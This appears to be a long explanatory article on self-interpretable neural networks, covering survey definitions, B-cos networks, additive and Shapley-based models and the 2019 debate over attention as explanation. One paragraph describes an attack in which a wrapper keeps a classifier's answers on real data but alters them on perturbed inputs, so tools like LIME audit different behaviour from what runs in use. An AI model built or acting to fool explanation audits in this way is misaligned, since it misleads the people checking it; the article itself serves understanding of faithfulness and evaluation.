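# Self-interpretable neural networks: the main families, how surveys classify them, and whether their explanations hold up

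## What makes a neural network self-interpretable?

A self-interpretable neural network outputs an explanation with each prediction, drawn from the parts of the network that computed the prediction. Researchers also call such networks ante-hoc, inherently interpretable or interpretable by design. The usual alternative is post-hoc explanation, which uses a separate method to explain what a trained network did. Interest in self-interpretable networks comes mostly from settings where someone has to judge a prediction before acting on it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun et al., 2025) gives the examples of doctors who read mammograms with a network's help and drug developers who need to know how a model predicts molecular interactions.

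### What a network computes

A network that identifies the species of a bird in a photograph receives the photograph as a grid of pixel values. The first layer multiplies those values by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. The next layer does the same to the first layer's results, and so on. The list of numbers a late layer produces is the network's learned representation of the photograph. The last layer turns this list into one score per species, and the species with the highest score is the output. During training, an algorithm compares the scores with the correct answers for thousands of photographs and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

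*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) uses a classifier of this sort on a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species. The classifier names the species correctly 84 percent of the time and represents each photograph with 8,192 numbers. Anyone with the file can read every weight, but the quantities the weights multiply have no names. Ji and colleagues describe how the early layers of image networks tend to respond to edges and textures and the deeper ones to parts of objects. Yet a single unit often mixes several patterns, so no one can tell from a high value what the network found in the photograph. Hendricks and colleagues give an example of an explanation at this level, in which the bird is a western grebe "because filter 2 has a high activation".

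*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a report from the developer Guide Labs, traces the problem to the training objective. Standard training rewards only correct predictions, so nothing pushes the representation to divide into units a person could name.

### Explaining the bird afterwards, or building the explanation in

One response is to leave the classifier as it is and study it from outside. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a widely used tool called LIME. LIME cuts the photograph into patches of neighboring pixels, blacks out random selections of them and records the classifier's score for each altered photograph. It then fits a small regression model that predicts the score from the patches left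 visible. The patches with the largest coefficients, perhaps the ones around the eye and beak, become the explanation. Another tool, Grad-CAM, colors each pixel by how much it contributes to the classification.

LIME is easy to apply because it needs no access to the classifier's internals, but its regression model only approximates the classifier in the neighborhood of one photograph. Photographs with blacked-out patches are also unlike the training data. Madsen and colleagues object that, with methods of this type, the change in score may therefore reflect how the network extrapolates rather than what the patch did in the original. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack that exploits the difference between real and altered inputs. A wrapper leaves a classifier's answers on real data unchanged but changes them on slightly altered inputs, so a tool such as LIME is tested on different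 behavior from what the system shows in use.

A network with a built-in explanation reaches the species by way of quantities that a person can name. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one part of it rates three properties of the photograph between 0 and 1: red eye 0.9, long white neck 0.8, hooked beak 0.1. A second part then computes

score(western grebe) = 2.0 × red eye + 1.5 × long white neck − 1.0 × hooked beak = 1.8 + 1.2 − 0.1 = 2.9.

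The three terms of the sum are the explanation. They are exact because the network computed its score by adding them. Setting "red eye" to zero lowers the score by exactly 1.8.

### Two definitions

The two published surveys that define the field draw its boundary in different places. Ji and colleagues name two key properties. In a self-interpretable network, "the model provides explanations simultaneously with its predictions", and the network is differentiable end to end, meaning that the output error can be used to calculate which way to adjust every weight, including those in the first layer. They add that the explanation should come from the network's internal representations, not from an external explainer.

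*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a criterion of causal necessity. A design counts as intrinsic if its readable components "lie on the critical computation path", so that modifying them directly alters the output. This definition does not depend on when the explanation is produced.

The bird classifier of Hendricks and colleagues outputs a species and a sentence of reasons. For a western grebe, the stated reasons are its long white neck, pointed yellow beak and red eye. A language network writes the sentence from the image features and the species that the classifier has already predicted. Changing the sentence would therefore not change the prediction, so the system fails the criterion of Gao and colleagues. Its status under the definition of Ji and colleagues is unclear. The sentence does accompany the prediction, and their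 survey includes "predict-and-explain" text models, which also give reasons alongside the answer, but a separately trained sentence writer resembles an external explainer. Hendricks and colleagues did not claim to report the classifier's workings. They distinguished introspection, which describes how a model reached its output, from justification, which describes how the visible evidence fits that output, and chose justification because they considered it more useful for non-experts.

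The causal criterion is a better guide than differentiability to whether an explanation is related to the prediction. Differentiability is a condition on training and does not directly help someone reading the explanation.

### Encoder and head

Most self-interpretable networks share a two-part form:

prediction = head(encoder(input)).

The encoder turns the raw input into units, such as "red eye", and the head turns those units into the prediction. In the invented example, the encoder produced the three ratings and the head computed the weighted sum.

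Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, offer a reason for the split. They call a function interpretable to a user if the user can translate the input into familiar terms, reason from those terms, and always reach the function's result. Nobody could check this over pixels, since even an image of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has 2^100 possible versions, about 10^30. Ten yes-or-no units have only 1,024 combinations, and a person could in principle check the head's output for each. This works only if the units capture everything in the input that bears on the prediction. On this account, interpretability also depends on the user and comes in degrees, since a user may reach the function's result on some inputs and not on others.

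A network can have an encoder and a simple head without being self-interpretable. An ordinary bird classifier with a weighted sum as its last layer has both, but it lacks units with a meaning. The causal criterion requires the units and their effect on the output through the head to be readable. The two key properties that Ji and colleagues list require a readable explanation but do not specify which part of the network it must describe, although in most of the designs they survey it describes the units and the head. Neither definition requires the encoder to be readable. Ji and colleagues concede that the step from input to concepts may be hard to understand and suggest examining it with post-hoc methods. An explanation can therefore attribute a higher score for western grebe to a red eye without showing how the network detected a red eye, or whether it detected one at all.

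The main families differ chiefly in their choice of units and head:

- Feature-contribution networks compute a number for each input feature and add these numbers up to get the prediction.
- Networks with attention or rationales weight the parts of an input, or select a few words or regions, and predict from the result.
- Prototype networks compare the input with learned reference cases and score each class by similarity.
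- Concept bottleneck models first predict properties that people can name and then predict the label from them.
- Equation and rule networks replace the usual layers with formulas or logical conditions that a person can write down.
- Readable language models build such structures, or sparse and modular ones, into a text generator; Steerling-8B from Guide Labs, for example, computes the score of each possible next piece of text as a sum of contributions from concepts plus a remainder.

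### Four test cases

A linear model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the products. Ji and colleagues classify it as traditional machine learning, but as a one-layer network it has both of their key properties. It also meets the causal criterion, because it computes its prediction by adding up those products. LIME's regression model can have the same form, but it is a post-hoc explanation because it did not make the prediction it explains. Interpretability also depends heavily on the inputs. A reader can learn something from coefficients on wing length and body weight, but hardly anything from coefficients on single pixels, since one pixel means nothing by itself.

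The definitions disagree about decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests (is the eye red? is the neck white?), and the path through them is both the computation and the explanation. Phillips and colleagues list decision trees among the most common self-interpretable models, and a tree easily meets the causal criterion. Ji and colleagues exclude trees from their definition because they do not fit the gradient-based training of neural networks. A hard yes-or-no split gives no gradient, so the tree's errors cannot train an encoder beneath it to find red eyes in pixels.

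Attention meets both definitions, but whether it is interpretable remains disputed. An attention layer gives each part of the input, such as each word of a sentence, a non-negative weight. The weights sum to one, and the layer passes on the weighted average. The network produces the weights along with its prediction, they are trained by gradient, and changing them generally changes the output. But *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on natural language processing, uses attention as its example of a method that people considered inherently interpretable until later experiments cast doubt on it. In one such experiment, researchers trained networks to mimic another network's decisions while showing different attention weights. A quantity that is part of the computation has some effect on the output, but its size may not match the size of that effect.

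Models with a side channel are the hardest to classify. Their head receives both the named units c and a set of unnamed numbers z, so that prediction = head(c, z). Designers add z because a fixed list of concepts rarely captures everything the task needs. Gao and colleagues still class these models as intrinsic, describing them as designs that give up part of the match between explanation and computation in exchange for capability. This fits the literal wording of both definitions, but a bird classifier with three named properties and 8,192 unnamed features would also qualify, even if the three properties barely affected its scores.

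Madsen and colleagues have proposed a stricter definition that deals with both of the last two cases. It holds relative to a stated kind of explanation and a stated set of interventions, that is, changes made by hand to the input or to a unit, and it has five conditions:

1. Nativeness: the variables in the explanation take part in computing the output. This is close to the criterion of Gao and colleagues.
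2. Agreement: the explanation predicts what an intervention will do. If the output score actually changes by Δ and the explanation implied a change of Δ̂, then |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ for a chosen tolerance ξ.
3. Validity: training has prepared the model for the states that the interventions create, unlike the blacked-out photographs above.
4. Interpretation: the human description of each variable accurately tells what the variable encodes.
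5. Coverage: the variables account for at least a chosen fraction ζ of the prediction, and the model reports the unexplained remainder.

The weighted sum in the bird example satisfies agreement with ξ = 0. Attention weights satisfy nativeness, but whether they satisfy agreement is disputed. A side channel is acceptable as long as coverage stays above the threshold and the remainder is disclosed. The definition comes from the developers of a model built to satisfy it, and it lets the designer choose both thresholds, so a model could qualify with a low ζ. Its advantage is that a reader can ask for both values. Madsen and colleagues also state that meeting the definition provides a guarantee about specified questions but does not make the whole model understandable.

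### Faithful and plausible explanations

None of this settles whether a given explanation is true. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for explanation methods, says its own definitions of interpretability describe "capacities, not guarantees of fidelity, causal validity, or user benefit". Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Writers on the subject had often conflated the two.

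The bird sentences can sound plausible without reflecting what the classifier used. In a follow-up, *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) reported that such explanation systems write fluently but may mention features that are typical of the species and absent from the photograph. Many cardinals have a black patch on the face, so a system can learn to write "black face" whenever the label is cardinal, whatever the photograph shows. If the face is hidden, the sentence still sounds like a birdwatcher's reasoning, but the classifier cannot have relied on the patch.

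Their remedy was a second model that tries to locate each phrase in the image and ranks sentences higher when it can find their phrases. They trained it partly on sentences with deliberately wrong details, such as a "yellow belly" changed to a "yellow beak". This makes the sentences describe the photograph more accurately, which helps readers who want to learn about birds, but it doesn't make them a more accurate account of how the classifier decided. The classifier might have recognized a grebe by the water around it, even though the sentence correctly mentioned the red eye. The human descriptions used in training could not have fixed this, because the people who wrote them were describing birds and didn't know how the classifier worked.

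The distinction matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation is the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it gives the judge no reason to doubt it.

A network that computes its prediction through readable parts doesn't need a separate explainer to approximate its reasoning, which removes one source of unfaithfulness. If the prediction is a weighted sum over named units, the explanation gives each unit's contribution exactly, but the names may not describe the units accurately. Madsen and colleagues therefore distinguish causal faithfulness, which concerns a variable's effect on the output, from semantic faithfulness, which concerns whether the description fits the variable and how much of the prediction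 the variables cover. A unit labeled "sports" that also carries information about gender can be causally faithful without being semantically faithful.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for inherently interpretable models over post-hoc explanation. In response, Jacovi and Goldberg warned that inherent interpretability is "a claim until proven otherwise", subject to the same tests as any post-hoc method. They also expected no explanation to be perfectly faithful and asked for ways to measure how faithful an explanation is. Such measures now exist, but they rest on different assumptions and their results can vary with the task and the model. For this reason, the 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still calls faithfulness "an open validation problem".

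## How can a network show what each input feature contributed?

A linear model has the form

f(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ + a₀,

and the product aᵢxᵢ is the attribution of feature i, the amount it added to the output. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, give three reasons why people can read such a model: the inputs are measured quantities, every coefficient has a sign and a size, and the terms add up without mixing. The drawback is rigidity, because an extra millimeter of wing has to count for the same amount in every bird.

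Feature-contribution networks keep the sum and loosen its terms. One design computes new coefficients for each input:

f(x) = a₁(x)x₁ + … + aₙ(x)xₙ + a₀.

The other replaces each product with a learned function of a single feature:

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ) + g₀.

In both designs, the feature contributions add up exactly to the network's output. This guarantees a good deal when each feature has its own function, but very little when the coefficients change with the input. However, a network with one function per feature cannot represent some simple functions.

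### Coefficients that depend on the input

Suppose two features each take the value 1 or −1 and the output is their product, f(x) = x₁x₂. The coefficients a₁(x) = x₂ and a₂(x) = 0 reproduce the output exactly and give feature 1 all the credit. The coefficients a₁(x) = 0 and a₂(x) = x₁ also reproduce it exactly but give feature 2 all the credit, and the average of the two pairs works too. For the input (1, 1), the explanation can therefore be 1 + 0, 0 + 1 or ½ + ½, and training for accuracy alone does not favor any of them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that, without further constraints, a model of this form is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep network.

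Designers therefore constrain the coefficients. Attention weights are one such constrained set. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola instead want the coefficients to change slowly. If the coefficients barely move in the neighborhood of an input, the network behaves there like an ordinary linear model, and aᵢ(x) predicts the effect of a small change in feature i. They enforce this in their self-explaining neural networks with a penalty based on the gradient ∇f(x), the list of rates at which the output changes as each input changes. For raw inputs, training minimizes

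classification error + λ · ‖∇f(x) − a(x)‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

The penalty also restricts what the network can compute. If the two features in the product can take any values, the input (2, 3) gives an output of 6 and a gradient of (3, 2). Coefficients equal to the gradient would give 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12, twice the true output, so no coefficients that reproduce the output exactly can bring the penalty to zero. A large λ pushes the network away from functions like this one.

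Coefficients that change slowly help little if the features are single pixels. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore put an encoder with a few output units h₁(x), …, hₖ(x) in front, and the network computes f(x) = Σ aᵢ(x)hᵢ(x). They call the units basis concepts, though nobody names them in advance. They train the network so that the units keep enough information for a decoder to rebuild the image, and so that few units are active at once. To learn what a unit responds to, a person looks at the training images that give it the highest values. On handwritten digits, one unit seemed to respond to diagonal strokes, which are common in 7s, and another to stylized 2s.

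The digit network classified 99.11 percent of test images correctly without the penalty and 98.7 percent with the strongest penalty tried. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also tested how stable the explanations were. Faint noise on a digit changed a conventional network's predicted probability by at most 0.0001, yet post-hoc explanations of that prediction changed considerably. They then searched near each input for the one that changed the explanation most, and their own networks' coefficients changed much less than the explanations from LIME and other post-hoc tools. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants' records with risk scores for reoffending, the penalized network gave more consistent explanations for two people whose records differed only in whether they were African American.

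This evidence is limited because the penalty trains the network to have slowly changing coefficients, so the test mostly confirms that training worked. Coefficients that never changed would get a perfect score even if they meant nothing. When the units are learned, the test divides the change in the coefficients by the change in the units, so an encoder whose units change sharply with slight noise could still do well. According to Ji and colleagues, later networks that adopted this framework have notably departed from its gradient penalty.

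### B-cos networks

Another way to constrain the coefficients is to change the arithmetic of every layer. The weighted sum that an ordinary unit computes from its input x and its weights w equals ‖w‖ · ‖x‖ · cos(x, w), where the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Long weights can thus produce a large output even for an input that matches them poorly. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, fix the length of the weights at 1 and raise the cosine to a power B:

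B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ · |cos(x, w)|^B · sign(cos(x, w)).

With B = 2 and an input of length 1, a cosine of 0.9 gives an output of 0.81, and a cosine of 0.3 gives 0.09. The well-matched input produces nine times the output of the poorly matched one, compared with three times in an ordinary unit with weights of length 1. The output can never exceed ‖x‖, and it reaches that limit only if the weights point exactly along the input. Böhle and colleagues train the network to give the correct class the highest possible score. Training can raise this score only by turning the weights toward patterns that occur in images of that class, and a larger B increases the pressure to do so.

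The output is still an exact sum of feature contributions, because it equals the ordinary product w · x scaled by |cos(x, w)|^(B−1). The 0.81 above is 0.9 × 0.9, the output of a linear unit with its weights scaled by 0.9 for this input. A layer therefore multiplies its input x by a matrix W(x) that depends on x. Two layers compute W₂(a)W₁(x)x, where a is the first layer's output, and the product of the two matrices is a single matrix.

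A small network with B = 2 illustrates the collapse. The input is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Two first-layer units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have cosines of 0.6 and 0.8 with the input and output 0.36 and 0.64. A second-layer unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.991 with those outputs and itself outputs 0.722. The shrunken weights are 0.6 and 0.8 in the first layer and 0.595 and 0.793 in the second. Multiplying them along each path gives a coefficient of 0.357 for x₁ and 0.635 for x₂. The contributions are 0.357 × 0.6 = 0.214 and 0.635 × 0.8 = 0.508, which add up to the output of 0.722. The same multiplication works through any number of layers, as long as no layer adds a constant. With B above 1, the layers are already non-linear, so the network doesn't need the separate non-linear functions of a standard design.

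Conventional networks that use the common non-linear function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, also reduce to one linear map per input, but with an added constant. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, note that the coefficients of such a map do not in general correspond to patterns the network has learned to match. So the case for B-cos networks depends more on alignment than on exactness.

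Even with alignment, a feature's contribution does not show how the output would change without that feature. For example, a B-cos unit with B = 2 and weights (1, 0), again with the input (0.6, 0.8), outputs 0.36. Of this, x₁ contributes 0.36 and x₂ contributes nothing. But if x₂ is set to zero, the input points in the same direction as the weights and the output rises to 0.6. The second feature had lowered the output by changing the angle, and the sum has no term for that effect. In Madsen and colleagues' terms, the contributions fail the agreement condition for this intervention. The form aᵢ(x)xᵢ also means that a feature with the value zero always contributes zero. Black pixels would therefore be missing from every explanation, so Böhle and colleagues give the network each color value r together with 1 − r.

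Their experiments replaced the layers of four standard image classifiers and trained the modified networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Accuracy rose by 0.6 percentage points for one classifier and fell by 1.1 to 1.9 points for the other three. With longer training, DenseNet-121, one of those three, matched its conventional version at 74.4 percent. On the smaller CIFAR-10 collection, accuracy fell from 93.8 percent at B = 1.25 to 92.4 percent at B = 2.5, while the explanations improved. Training and inference took up to 60 percent longer than for conventional networks of the same size.

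One test of the B-cos explanations used 500 collages of nine photographs, each from a different class, and measured how much of the positive contribution to a class fell on the right photograph. The B-cos contributions scored close to the maximum, and none of the post-hoc methods did as well on either the B-cos or the conventional networks. Because the test measures only which photograph the contributions fall on, it cannot establish that they fall on the right part of it. The explanations also helped to find faults, such as several units that responded to watermarks.

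### B-cos networks for text and graphs

Böhle and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, which takes a lot of computation for large models. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) instead converted already-trained networks. The converted networks were as interpretable as those of Böhle and colleagues and often more accurate, with a fraction of the training computation. The method also worked on CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

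In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) applied the conversion to BERT and two similar language models, used as text classifiers. They removed all added constants, set B to 1.5 and trained each model on its task. Accuracy fell by about 1 percent on news topics and on hate speech. On film reviews it fell by 4.21 points, from 94.06 to 89.85 percent, and a long extra round of pretraining recovered about half the loss.

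They measured faithfulness partly by masking the words that the explanation ranked highest and recording how far the predicted probability dropped. The B-cos explanations beat the best post-hoc explanations of conventional BERT by an average of 14.63 points. Part of that gap comes from the model rather than the explanation. On the news task, LIME scored 44.95 when it explained conventional BERT and 57.99 when it explained the B-cos version, compared with 64.22 for the built-in explanation. Masking words may have a larger effect on a B-cos model's predictions. A second test joined texts of different classes and checked where the contributions fell. The built-in explanations scored highest on two tasks, but on film reviews they scored 70.27, slightly below the 71.29 of a post-hoc method applied to conventional BERT.

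At high values of B, alignment was stronger, but the model relied on fewer words, including some misleading ones. In the hate-speech data, 49 percent of the test examples containing the word "black" carried the positive label. Conventional BERT predicted that label for 53 percent of them, and the B-cos models predicted it for 57 percent at B = 1.5 and 74 percent at B = 2.5. In this case, the B-cos design increased reliance on a misleading word, although its explanations make such reliance easier to spot.

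All these language models are classifiers that process a whole passage at once. Madsen and colleagues argue that faithful input attribution is harder to enforce when a model generates text from left to right, which is one reason they built a model that can fill in words in any order.

Groß and colleagues extended the method to graph networks, whose inputs are nodes joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, so that each atom gets its own contribution. Switching to B-cos lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.80 to 0.72 on one chemical dataset and from 0.79 to 0.73 on another. On handwritten digits turned into graphs, the B-cos network scored 0.93, while the conventional network scored between 0.86 and 0.90 in different measurements. They also built a set of molecules in which eight known atoms determine the label. The overlap between the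 eight highest-ranked atoms and the true ones was 0.96 out of 1 for the B-cos network and 0.83 for the best competitor. They call this a measure of plausibility, because it compares the explanation with the right answer rather than with the network's computation. For faithfulness they rely on the exact sum, which does not resolve the deletion problem.

Networks from other families can also use the exact sum. *FaCT* (2025) combines B-cos layers with units that stand for concepts. It traces each concept's contribution to the output and each pixel's contribution to the concept, which makes the encoder interpretable too.

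### One function per feature

Agarwal and colleagues introduced the neural additive model in 2021. It trains a small separate network for each feature and adds up their outputs. The network for wing length receives only the wing length, so a given wing length always contributes the same amount. Its output can be plotted as a curve against wing length, and the curves for all the features make up the entire model. In models whose coefficients change with the input, by contrast, each explanation holds for one input. Ji and colleagues describe a type of unit in neural additive models that multiplies its input by an exponential of the weight, which lets a curve jump where a feature's effect changes abruptly.

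Changing a feature from u to v changes the output by exactly gᵢ(v) − gᵢ(u), whatever the other features are. B-cos contributions don't match the effect of changing a feature in this way. However, the predictions don't fully determine the curves. Adding 5 to one curve and subtracting 5 from another leaves every prediction the same, so designers have to fix the level of each curve by convention. And if two features always rise and fall together, the data determine only the sum of their curves, so the effect may be attributed to wing length after one training run and to body weight after the next, with equal accuracy.

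The larger limitation is what the model cannot represent. Return to two features with the values 1 and −1, independent and equally likely, and to the output x₁x₂. An additive model would have to satisfy four equations:

g₁(1) + g₂(1) = 1

g₁(−1) + g₂(−1) = 1

g₁(1) + g₂(−1) = −1

g₁(−1) + g₂(1) = −1

(The constant g₀ can be part of g₁.) The left sides of the top two equations add up to the same four terms as those of the bottom two, but the right sides add up to 2 for the top pair and −2 for the bottom pair, so no functions satisfy all four equations. The best additive model by squared error predicts 0 every time, as it would with no features. Both of its curves are flat, which would suggest that neither feature matters, even though the two together determine the output completely.

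A pairwise term g₁₂(x₁, x₂) solves the problem, and a person can still inspect it as a surface or a heat map. But the number of possible terms grows quickly. Twenty features have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and 1,048,575 possible terms when all orders are included. Few people can picture a function of three variables, let alone check a thousand of them. Ji and colleagues describe several ways to keep only a few terms. Some models add a penalty during training that drives most terms to zero. Others prune terms afterwards. For example, GAMI-Net keeps a pair only if it has already kept an individual curve for at least one of the two features.

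Pairwise terms also make each feature's contribution ambiguous again. If the pair term is x₁x₂ + x₁, the second part depends only on x₁ and belongs in that feature's curve, but moving it there doesn't change the predictions. Some designs therefore require that a higher-order term contain nothing a lower-order term could express. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks avoid multi-feature terms by stacking one-variable functions in layers, but their output is no longer a simple sum over the inputs.

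### Built-in Shapley values

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the credit among features that act together. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the output when features are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. For the product x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), the expected output is 0 when neither feature is known, still 0 when one is known, and 1 when both are known. The feature added last therefore contributes the whole 1, and since each feature comes last in one of the two orders, each has a Shapley value of ½. Ji and colleagues list four properties of this division: the values add up to the output, they combine linearly across models, a feature without effect receives zero, and features with identical effects receive equal shares. Of the three explanations that fit the product exactly, only ½ + ½ satisfies the last property.

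Most tools that use Shapley values are post-hoc. They need a stand-in for each missing feature, often a fixed reference value, and the result depends on that choice. SHAPNet builds the calculation into its layers but still needs a reference. SASANet, the subject of *Toward Faithful Neural Network Intrinsic Interpretation With Shapley Additive Self-Attribution* (2025), learns to predict from any subset of the features, so its own output for a subset serves as that subset's value. Averaging over every order in which features can be added would be too slow, since twenty features have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. SASANet instead trains its attributions toward that average, and the paper proves that they converge to the Shapley values of the network's output. On several public datasets, SASANet was more accurate than earlier self-attributing networks and comparable with common opaque models.

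The proof applies to a well-trained network and one definition of a fair share. At the input (1, 1), the product x₁x₂ and the average (x₁ + x₂)/2 both output 1, and each feature has a Shapley value of ½ under both. But if x₁ switches to −1, the product falls by 2 and the average by only 1. Correct Shapley values therefore don't determine how much the output changes when a feature changes.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) generalizes the point. It argues that "faithful" only partly specifies how an explanation should relate to a model's behavior, and that existing criteria specify the rest in different ways. Its practical case is a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing which reasons to give in notices of adverse decisions. The procedure ranks possible sets of reasons by their average Shapley-type contribution. Someone refused a loan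 might want to know which change would reverse the decision, and a fair division of the score does not necessarily show that.

### Proving which features matter

All the designs so far divide up a single prediction. A different question is which features the outcome depends on at all, and statistical guarantees are possible for the answer. *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Tan, Liu and Lin, 2026) places a matrix B in front of an ordinary deep network g, so that the prediction is g(Bx). (This B is unrelated to the exponent in B-cos networks.) Each row of B is a weighted combination of the features. Training penalizes whole rows and columns, which drives many of them to zero. A zero column removes a feature from the model, and a zero row removes a combination. The linear encoder is readable and the head is opaque, the reverse of the usual arrangement.

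Tan and colleagues prove that the probability that the method identifies the smallest sufficient number of combinations, features and network weights approaches one as the number of training examples grows. The proof assumes, among other things, that the true effects are strong enough to stand out and that the penalties are suitably sized. They also derive a bound on the prediction error that shrinks roughly as n^(−2β/(d₀+2β)), where n is the number of examples, β measures the smoothness of the true function and d₀ is the number of combinations needed, however many features the data contain. With β = 2 and five combinations, the exponent is −0.44. If 200 combinations were needed, it would be −0.02, and more data would barely lower the bound. They also derive significance tests for single features and for combinations.

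The rows of B are hard to interpret because mixing them and undoing the mixture inside g leaves every prediction unchanged, so Tan and colleagues have to choose one version by convention. A zero column stays zero under any such mixing, so the choice of features is more reliable than the meaning of any combination.

In one simulation with 200 features and five true combinations, the method found 4.4 combinations on average, and its prediction error was 0.156, compared with 0.356 for a plain network. The gains on real data varied. On a dataset of blog posts, the error fell from 0.424 to 0.363, using about 31 of the 280 features. The paper's headline result, a 30 percent lower error than other networks that select features, comes from data on gene activity and cognitive test scores for 295 participants in a study of Alzheimer's disease. Compared with a plain network on the same data, the error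 fell only from 0.431 to 0.416, well within the variation between runs.

The gene data also show that the method can select features that are not statistically significant. Across repeated runs it consistently chose 64 genes, several of which earlier research had linked to the disease. Of the 64, 14 had p-values above 0.05, including three at 1.0000, so the paper's own test found no evidence that those genes matter. The selection explains even less for images, because the network kept 716 of the 784 pixels on a collection of clothing photographs.

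## Do attention weights and selected passages explain a prediction?

Attention weights are input-dependent coefficients that sum to one, so they look like shares of responsibility for the prediction. In 2019, researchers debated whether that interpretation is justified. Later experiments mostly support the skeptics. The weights contain some information about what a model used, but nobody can tell how much without intervening on the model. A stricter design selects a few words and passes only those to the predictor, but the choice of words can itself reveal the answer.

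### From scores to a weighted sum

Take a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. An encoder turns each word into a vector, and the attention layer then works in three steps:

1. It gives each word i a score sᵢ, which measures how well the word's vector matches a learned "query" vector.
2. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights: αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ).
3. The layer multiplies each word's value vector vᵢ by its weight and adds up the results: output = Σ αᵢvᵢ.

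The head predicts from this sum. Each word has one weight, so developers often display the weights as a heat map over the text.

The attention heat map doesn't show the value vectors. Suppose a review consists of the words "dull film" and each word's value vector is a single number, where a negative number counts toward a negative verdict.

| Word | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
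| film | 2 | 0.88 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| dull | 0 | 0.12 | −5 | −0.60 |

The output is −0.51, almost entirely because of "dull", but the heat map highlights "film".

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern in the language model BERT. The marker that separates two passages receives some of the largest attention weights, but its weighted vectors are small because the vectors tend to be short where the weights are large (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words, weight and length are almost unrelated (−0.06). BERT also gives frequent, uninformative words shorter vectors but not lower weights.

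Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector corrects for this, but not for the way most encoders mix information from other words into each word's vector. The vector for "film" may therefore encode that the film is dull. A large weight on "film" would then correctly show which vector the network used, but the heat map would highlight the wrong word.

### The dispute of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain an output, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the output. Jain and Wallace mainly tested recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, so each word's vector can contain information from every other word.

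The rank correlation between the attention weights and a gradient-based measure, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.37 on film reviews and around 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. It rose to about 0.65 on both datasets with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately.

For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network fixed and replaced only the attention weights. The network scored one review containing the phrase "what a waste of time" at 0.01, meaning clearly negative, with high attention on "waste". They found other weights that concentrated on "was" and gave the same score. Even randomly shuffling the weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006. Such alternatives exist partly because different weights can produce the same weighted average. If three words have the values 3, 1 and −1, the weights (0, 1, 0) and (½, 0, ½) both give an output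 of 1, although the first heat map shows only the middle word and the second leaves it out.

One notable exception was when the network predicted from a hospital discharge summary that a patient had diabetes. In those cases, changing the weights did change the output. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few words in these summaries are strong evidence on their own.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer, whatever words those vectors represent. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one and ran the head again. Removing the vector with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in the networks they examined most closely, neither removal changed the predicted class for 84 to 90 percent of the test documents.

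They then removed items in order of attention weight until the predicted class changed, and repeated this with a ranking based on gradients. In every network with an encoder, the gradient ranking changed the class with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In networks without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Both papers found attention most misleading when the encoder had already mixed information from different words.

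Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but rejected the argument based on alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each review without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed several other tests. One replaces the learned weights with equal weights for all words. On a collection of news articles, this lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention hardly mattered there and the dataset could not show whether attention explains predictions. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test retrains the network from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much between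 runs that the alternative weights Jain and Wallace had found looked less remarkable.

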